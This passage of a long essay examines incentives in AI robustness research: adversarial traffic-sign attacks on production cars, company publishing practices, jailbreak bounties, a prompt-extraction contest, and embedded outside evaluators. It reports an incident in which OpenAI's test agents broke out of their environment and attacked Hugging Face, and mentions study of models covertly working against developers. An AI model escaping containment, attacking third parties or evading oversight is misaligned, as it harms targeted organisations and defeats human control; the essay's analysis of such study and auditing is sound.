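These estimates are rough, partly because multiplying the rates assumes that success at one distance is independent of success at another. If the same sunlight helps the attack along the whole road, the true rate could be higher. The team also knew only that one second was enough for a car to register a sign, so they averaged over values of t from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. For the 2018 attack at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs a full second but about 2% if it needs half a second.

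For safety, the team drove at only 5 mph in the rooftop test, which gave the car more time to register each sign than it would have in normal traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to register a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of preventing this each second, the formula gives the attack about a 9% chance of hiding the sign for the whole 50 metres at 5 mph and a 68% chance at 30 mph. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work better at higher speeds.

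Memory can't be the whole explanation. The only car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the only car the attacks fooled did remember them. The team's estimated system-level rates for six other models that the attacks weren't designed for averaged 12.6%, nearly twice the rate on the cars. The cars' own models may differ too much from the ones researchers use.

### Altered signs that did fool a car

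Five years earlier, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a supplier to the car industry, had reported a much higher success rate in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They altered speed limit signs so that a car would read the wrong number, set them up around a test track in the Negev desert, and drove an unnamed production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

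That 40% applies only to signs that Morgulis and colleagues expected to work. They started with about 1,500 designs, screened them on another model, and printed only a small selection of the best. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an altered sign fools a car, but a reasonable guide to what a patient attacker could achieve, since an attacker can also discard designs that fail.

The two studies also score a blank display in opposite ways. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the altered sign, because they considered that a valid response. They did count it as a success when the recognition system unexpectedly froze for about a minute. Wang, Xie and colleagues treated a missing sign as the attacker's goal. The 40% and 6.67% figures therefore measure different things, and the difference between them doesn't show that cars became safer.

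A later result fits the memory formula better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a new attack that makes cars detect signs that aren't there. It succeeded in 97% of runs on two commercial cars, with ten runs in each scenario. The formula predicts that making a car detect a false sign should be easier than hiding a real one, but the attack was also new, so the test can't show how much each factor contributed. Two of the researchers had also worked on the rooftop study, so this isn't an independent replication.

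### What it costs to test real cars

*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* attributes the shortage of system-level tests mainly to cost and effort. A self-driving research vehicle can cost $250,000, and a team also needs a test site, engineering time and a way to keep people safe. Simulators are cheaper but take a lot of work to adapt. The survey reports system-level tests in all the attack papers on drones in an earlier review, and in 94% of those on speech recognition, and concludes that driving research is lagging behind. But a drone or a speech recogniser is also much cheaper to test as a whole, so the comparison supports the cost explanation at least as well as one based on weak incentives.

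Cost is less of an obstacle when the question is narrower. Wang, Xie and colleagues studied what ordinary cars show their drivers, so they didn't need a research vehicle. Testing each car took just over two hours, with 14 signs and three runs per sign. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the changing daylight would have made the runs hard to compare. Their paper appeared at a leading security conference, so system-level work can also earn academic credit.

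The team could not inspect the cars' software, so they could only guess why an attack worked on one car's stop sign display but not on its speed limit display. Testing an open model is much better for finding causes, and researchers need such tests to develop a repair.

The team informed the makers of all four cars and agreed not to identify the models. The paper reports no response from the makers and mentions no legal threats, but naming a car with an unrepaired flaw could plausibly lead to a dispute with its maker, and anonymity reduces that risk. Because of the anonymity, owners can't tell whether their car is the vulnerable one, and another team would have to test all five models to be sure of repeating the result.

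The university's publicity emphasised the successful attacks. In March 2025, UC Irvine (2025) announced that its researchers had shown "for the first time" that stickers on road signs can confuse self-driving vehicles, although Harman had fooled a production car with altered signs in 2019. The announcement quoted one of the researchers on Waymo's robotaxis, which weren't among the cars tested. A headline about 28 failures out of 30 would have described the study better but probably attracted fewer readers.

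The results may also become outdated quickly, because they describe each car's software on the day of the test. An update could remove the flaw in the stop sign display or introduce a new one. A researcher can rerun an attack on a saved copy of an open model years later, but may be unable to restore a car's old software.

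## What companies study, publish and keep to themselves

A company that runs a language model can watch it fail in daily use, but outsiders usually learn about those failures only if the company publishes them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research published by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They counted 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

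Strauss and colleagues distinguish pre-deployment research, which studies a model before release, from post-deployment research, which studies how it behaves in use. They found that companies concentrated on testing and alignment (training a model to behave as people intend). Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of models in use.

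### How the papers were labelled

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It contains nothing from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues added papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model's tests and risks.

Each institution received credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. The company papers averaged 78 citations and the university papers 22, so the topics companies choose probably influence other researchers more than their number of papers suggests.

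To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "robustness" and "security". They then used an OpenAI model to filter out matches that weren't about safety and to put each remaining paper into one of eight categories. They don't report checking the model's labels against a person's, and they variously call the model o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

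The categories favour the finding about pre-release work because the alignment category has "pre-deployment" in its name, so every paper in it counts as pre-deployment research. It includes some papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even though sycophancy affects people who use the finished product. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and recounted such papers by keyword for the 4% figure.

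The study has no separate category for robustness. Work on small changes to inputs falls under testing, and work on adversarial attacks falls under privacy and security, so the study can't show how much robustness research companies do.

### A difference of about 26 papers

Universities devoted only a slightly larger share of their generative AI papers to high-risk areas than companies did, 217 of 3,578 (6.1%) compared with 67 of 1,527 (4.4%). These totals include papers unrelated to safety. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers on high-risk areas, or 26 more, in just over five years. But companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general, 16% compared with 12%.

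The table gives the number of papers on each high-risk topic, with its share of all the papers from that group.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Effects on users' behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
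| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Medicine, misinformation and finance account for the whole gap. Several of the universities have medical schools, whose staff write about hospitals, so part of the gap may be unrelated to what companies want to hide. The companies published twice the universities' share on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. A commercial incentive could explain this, since customers notice these errors, but factual errors are also fairly easy to score.

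The keyword searches were crude. The medical search matched words such as "hospital" and "clinician" and could miss a paper that mentions only patients. The finance search counted any paper with "financial" in its title or abstract, so a paper on summarising financial reports could count as research on a high-risk area. Only 18% of the papers the finance search found were about safety.

Some figures also differ within the paper. The text gives 57 university papers on medicine, while the table gives 53. The topics in the table add up to 220 and 70 papers instead of 217 and 67, perhaps because a few papers matched two searches. The text puts the universities' lead on medicine and misinformation at "3 or 5 times", but its numbers give about six times. These discrepancies don't reverse the comparison, though with 70 papers the companies' share would round to 5%.

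Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to a belief among AI researchers that advanced models could cause a catastrophe, but they didn't test either explanation. The belief isn't an incentive, and a researcher who holds it might choose the same topics at a university.

The two percentages may also be low for different reasons. Companies may not want to publish what they find in their records of how people use their models, and universities can't get those records, even though they want to publish.

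### Reasons to hold a paper back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the new rules, which included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. An embargo that long could delay a paper about a flaw in a language model until after the company has replaced the model.

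According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competition explains holding back the work on Google's models more easily, since publicizing OpenAI's weaknesses would help DeepMind compete. DeepMind may therefore also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

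The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). All three articles rely on that one report. Carlini's public note a month earlier about slow approvals is further evidence, unless he was one of the seven.

Meta made a similar change in 2025, requiring papers from FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, to go through an additional review, according to Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Some employees said this limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. In April 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes as a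 shift away from its earlier open-source strategy.

Reputation is another reason to hold a paper back, and the clearest accusation concerns economic research. Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope (beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Tom Cunningham, an economist who left, wrote of a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. His complaint wasn't about robustness, but a paper showing that a safety filter fails could embarrass a company in the same way.

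Contracts can discourage criticism even after someone leaves. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause that barred some Google DeepMind staff in Britain from ever criticising the company. After protests, a Google executive told staff in October 2026 that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. British law voids such a clause where it would stop a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but a researcher might still wonder whether a paper about a flaw in Gemini, Google's language model, counts as criticism.

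Companies also have legal reasons for silence. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed records of a model's use could reveal bias or privacy leaks, which no firm wants to advertise. They cite nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers but found only two company papers on copyright. Universities had only three, though those lawsuits weren't aimed at them, so fear of being sued can't fully explain the low count. The keywords were also narrow, so a paper on detecting whether a book was in the training data would count only if its title or abstract used one of the listed phrases.

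Secrecy can also make it harder to design an adaptive attack on a defence. Zhang quotes a survey of model stealing that was "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of threat. If companies have such defences but keep them private, counts of published papers exaggerate how far attacks are ahead of defences.

Firms guard the design of their models for commercial reasons too. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers during an investigation into a leak, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. All three denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Outsiders can't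 tell who is right about the leak, but if Korbak is right about the fear, the firings could discourage conversations that OpenAI would have allowed.

### Whether the rules reduced publication

Almost all of this evidence is testimony, much of it anonymous, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some of it is milder and on the record. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage says he left partly for more freedom to publish, but he still calls OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

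Counting papers doesn't settle the question. Strauss and colleagues found that output fell steeply at Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2024, but it also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. A policy at DeepMind can't explain the declines at those universities.

Researchers also publish less when they move to other work. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 Financial Times analysis showing that most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had been reassigned within a year. Any who now build products may write fewer papers, even if nobody stops them from publishing.

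The most direct test would be to count how many papers staff submitted for approval before and after a rule changed, and how many the company approved. Only the companies have those figures, and even those figures would exclude papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal.

### Papers, system cards and incident reports

Companies do publish some unflattering and detailed work. A month after the Financial Times report, Google DeepMind released *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes the adaptive attacks it runs against successive versions of its own model. Google DeepMind staff also helped break Google's commercial filter in the retest of twelve defences. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, but two of them describe how Google screens advertisements. Strauss and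 colleagues also cite Microsoft's account of what it learned from attacking 100 of its own generative AI products.

System cards can appear on the day a model is released, months before a conference could publish a paper. But the company chooses which tests to include, and no referee can ask for a stronger attack. The company also largely decides whether to publish the card on time. Google released a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model publicly available as a preview, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The lawmakers complained that the card lacked any substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind defended its conduct in a statement to Fortune.

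Incident reports became another way of publishing in 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July and added dated updates. On 26 August it released a longer document, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

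OpenAI's report disclosed that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company concerned only with its reputation would probably have left this out. But the attack had hit another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet. Its openness in this case is therefore weak evidence of how it treats failures that nobody outside the company knows about.

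The outside investigators had limited access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The warning signs had appeared weeks before the breach, so most of them probably fell outside that period.

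A commenter on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The complaint about the review's scope is fair, but outsiders would know less without the review.

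According to METR, Anthropic had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, and METR had itself documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every incident systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Without a full log, readers can't tell whether the published incidents are typical or just the ones companies couldn't hide.

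These reports give outsiders details of a complex failure that a benchmark score would leave out. But the agents at OpenAI were in an internal test, and the gap that Strauss and colleagues describe is about products customers are using, so OpenAI's report only partly fills it.

### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI states in a heading of its report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. This claim about a whole system may well be true, but to test it, an outsider would need those safeguards, the agents' logs and the model version OpenAI was using.

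Smaller claims run into the same problem, because companies can change a closed model, or the filters around it, without telling anyone. Suppose a researcher tries 100 attack prompts on a chatbot in March and 60 succeed. In June she tries the same prompts and only 20 succeed. (These figures are invented.) If m is the share of attacks that would work on the model alone, and b is the share of those that a filter blocks, the success rate she sees is

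$$s = m(1-b)$$

The fall from 60% to 20% could mean that the company improved the model, lowering m from 0.6 to 0.2 without a filter. It could also mean that the model is as weak as before and a new filter blocks two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise work, since 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. In that case, an attacker who gets around the filter would again succeed 60% of the time. The company may also have trained the model to refuse those particular prompts.

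The difference matters to other businesses that build on the model. Strauss and colleagues point out that many of the protections in a company's own chatbot may be missing when another firm connects to the model directly. That firm could read that 20% of attacks succeed and end up with a product in which 60% do.

With an open model, the researcher could save both versions and measure m without the filter. This gives academics a good reason to study open models, even ones that fewer people use. Guaranteed access to fixed versions of closed models would remove part of the difficulty of studying them, but researchers still wouldn't see how a product behaves with real customers.

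Researchers need usage records, but Strauss and colleagues say companies keep these to themselves, along with incident reports and internal test results. Anthropic has published Clio, a privacy-preserving method for studying conversations, but Strauss and colleagues object that it covers people who use Anthropic's own app and leaves out businesses that connect to the model directly. Outsiders otherwise depend on a few collections of chat logs and on incidents that reach the press.

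Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from press reports because they don't know how many conversations went well. If reported failures double in a year while use of the product triples, the rate of reported failures has fallen by a third, but a reader who sees only the reports would conclude that the product was getting worse.

Companies have at least one good reason to keep the records closed, since conversations with a chatbot can be very private. That reason would hold even without competition or lawsuits. But privacy is no reason to withhold a list of model versions and the dates they changed, and that list alone would help the researcher in the example.

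In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities can't compete with companies at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and keeping it reproducible. They also say that universities are finding it harder to reproduce or contest results from proprietary models. Academics can still find errors in a company's reasoning, as others found impossible accuracy figures in published defences, but only if the company publishes enough detail to reveal them.

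## Attempts to change the incentives

The easiest reform is to change what reviewers ask for. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues gave authors and reviewers a checklist for testing defences. They wanted each paper to state a precise threat model, include an adaptive attack, and come with public code and models. They also listed checks that take almost no expertise, which a reviewer who couldn't build an attack could still apply to the reported results. For example, a larger perturbation budget should never make an attack less successful, and a large enough budget should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

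It's hard to tell how much the checklist achieved. Adaptive attacks were already becoming more common when it appeared, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues later examined still failed. Sabre passed peer review in 2024 despite reporting a score that the large-budget check rules out. Most researchers who turned to language models stopped following the advice on adaptive attacks, according to Nasr and colleagues, partly because strong attacks on text take far more computation than attacks on images.

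### Code that other people can run

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 security papers, and only half came with public code. They want researchers to adopt a "just culture", which treats mistakes as a normal product of how people organise work and as something to learn from. If researchers release their code, others can find and correct errors in it, as Carlini did when he fixed one line of Sabre's evaluation.

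Security conferences reward authors for sharing their code. Volunteers on an artifact evaluation committee check that the code is available and runs, and the paper gets a badge. *"Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility"* (Olszewski et al., 2023) examined nearly 750 papers on machine learning security from the leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. It found no statistically significant difference in how often authors shared code and data before and after the committees began. But code that the committees had evaluated worked more often.

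The badge seems to have improved the code that people shared without persuading more of them to share it. This before-and-after comparison comes closer to testing an incentive than most of the evidence in this field, but it can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same years. Since 2025, USENIX Security has instead required authors to share their materials or explain why they haven't. Even then, a committee's confirmation that the code runs doesn't show that the attack in it works well.

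Other reforms give credit for work that doesn't produce a score. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) also accepts them, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* appeared at its first meeting in February 2023. These venues have made it easier to publish criticism of the field, but an author who follows a position paper's advice may still have to get a less impressive result past ordinary reviewers.

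### Prizes for breaking a system

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made a protected version of its model answer all ten forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying and that none succeeded. This prototype also refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical as a product.

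In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version of its defence against jailbreaks online and let the public attack it. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the task. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Unlike most published tests of defences, this one paid outsiders for finding failures.

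An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret. Suppose someone has a chance p of winning a prize B and values an hour of their time at w. The number of hours worth spending is

$$h = \frac{pB}{w}$$

A hypothetical participant who has a 10% chance of winning $15,000 and values their time at $100 an hour could reasonably spend 15 hours looking for a flaw. Participants in Anthropic's first contest averaged about 16 hours. A criminal who could make $1 million from the same flaw, with the same odds and hourly rate, could reasonably spend 1,000 hours. An unclaimed bounty therefore shows that the system withstood roughly the amount of effort the prize could justify.

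Bounties reward single findings. The hunter earns nothing for working out how common a flaw is or for fixing it, and a second person who finds it independently may earn nothing. The sponsor also decides which flaws count. The public version of Anthropic's contest was about chemical weapons, so it would not have rewarded a participant for noticing that the model gave bad medical advice.

A 2024 contest at SaTML came closer to rewarding both attack and defence. Teams first built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret, then tried to extract the secrets that other teams had protected. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers got past every defence at least once. The released dataset contains more than 137,000 of the attack conversations, which other researchers can study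 without running their own contest. The contest covered a fairly narrow task, as do other tests with a planted secret.

### What public money bought

In 2019 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. The programme funded theory, defences against broad classes of attack, and ways of testing defences in realistic scenarios. Grants like this let research groups spend time on shared tools that would be hard to publish on their own.

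By the end of 2021, GARD's teams had released a testing platform called Armory, an expanded version of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, training materials, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. APRICOT is a good example of how a sponsor can change what researchers work on, because printing patches and photographing them outdoors takes more effort than downloading an existing dataset such as CIFAR-10.

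The programme delivered tools, but it is less clear whether it gave anyone a robust system, since the later retests found no general defence. The programme also can't show what the same researchers would have done without the money. Sponsors shape research questions as employers do, and a military agency will prefer some threats to others, but here the sponsor's preferences led researchers to study physical attacks that the main leaderboards left out.

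### Permission to test and records to study

Outsiders can also face penalties for doing reliability research. According to Stanford HAI, leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, so a researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot to see what it will reveal risks a ban or legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter to ask for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't punish people who test their systems in good faith.

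A safe harbour places little burden on a company and would remove a real deterrent for researchers, particularly doctoral students who can't afford a lawyer. But it wouldn't give researchers access to a company's usage records.

Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers structured access to telemetry, the logs and other measurements that a product generates in use. They point out that commercial monitoring tools already collect such data in fairly standard forms, which makes outside access increasingly feasible. The obstacle is that the logs could be used against the company in court. They expect that either legislators would have to limit this liability or researchers would have to settle for partnerships between companies and public bodies. The proposal also needs to address users' privacy, because limiting a company's liability does not protect the people whose conversations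 are in the logs.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which OpenAI's Sam Altman called "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI set out seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

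Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. It acknowledged that it can't make all its safety evidence public, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, and presented evaluators as people who could see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms, along with those for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that has much less freedom.

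A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. The table compares three of the arrangements.

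| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
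| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Critics said OpenAI's scheme fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz agrees that the company hasn't met the pledge, but is glad that it chose credible partners without being forced to.

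These schemes mostly concern what a model might do on its own, rather than what an attacker could make it do. The closest equivalent to an adaptive attack is METR's planned assessment of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models, which follows an earlier stress test. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on an arrangement that includes adversarial testing. Even METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, so the most generous of these arrangements excludes the records that Strauss and colleagues want.

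### Whether access buys silence

An evaluator who needs a company's permission has reasons to be tactful. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their evaluators, and a nonprofit that embarrasses one of them may not be invited back.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is the best evidence against the worry that evaluators trade their judgement for access. METR wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised its use of a staff survey in particular. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but said the models might already have crossed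 Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Redaction is a more serious problem. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made the work harder for others to check, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. (This assessment began before the September pledge and is separate from it.)

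That reason may be good. METR listed what it couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to take the conclusion on trust. A RobustBench score is much less interesting, but anyone can download the model and check the score.

OpenAI's rules on conversations with staff could also discourage employees from raising problems. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI fired earlier in the autumn believe they were fired because of how they had communicated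 with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Payment creates another conflict of interest. METR relies on donations and takes no fee, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz compared Goodfire's role to contract work because its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Such work may well make the models safer, but it's odd to count it as outside scrutiny.

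Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that no investigation is truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. The magazine has its own interest in the matter because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. METR's work at Anthropic wouldn't fully meet the article's standard either, but that work produced public disagreements that a company's own report would probably have left out.

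### Duties in law

All of these schemes are voluntary. Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules." A legal requirement to use outside experts would remove that choice and create paying customers for people who measure robustness.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that makers must address where appropriate. It sets no minimum score but requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the drafters evidently knew that usable ones were missing.

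A manufacturer that has to demonstrate robustness needs an affordable test that regulators will accept and that it can run on its own product. Academic researchers have had little reason to develop one. This requirement could give manufacturers a reason to pay for comparisons of cost and memory use, which Cullen and colleagues said were hard to publish.

The law could equally create demand for the easiest test that satisfies it. If the rules accepted a fixed set of attacks, a company could comply by using a defence like those that Nasr and colleagues broke, which had looked nearly perfect against such a set. A competitor that paid for a harder test would spend more money and report a worse result.

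Detailed standards can help a little. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published guidance calling for reports that others can replicate and for quality checks such as reading test transcripts. SecureBio follows published principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A robustness standard would also have to specify how hard the tester must try, perhaps as a minimum number of queries and hours of skilled work, and somebody would have to raise the minimum as attacks improved.

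The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks work. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for independent verification, with its own engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

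A market for audits can produce inaccurate ones, as an experiment outside AI showed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution.

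AI companies currently choose their evaluators, and some pay them, so assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund look worth copying. Rechecking results would be harder than it is for chimney emissions, which a second inspector can measure again, because a second tester who fails to break a model may have run a weak attack.
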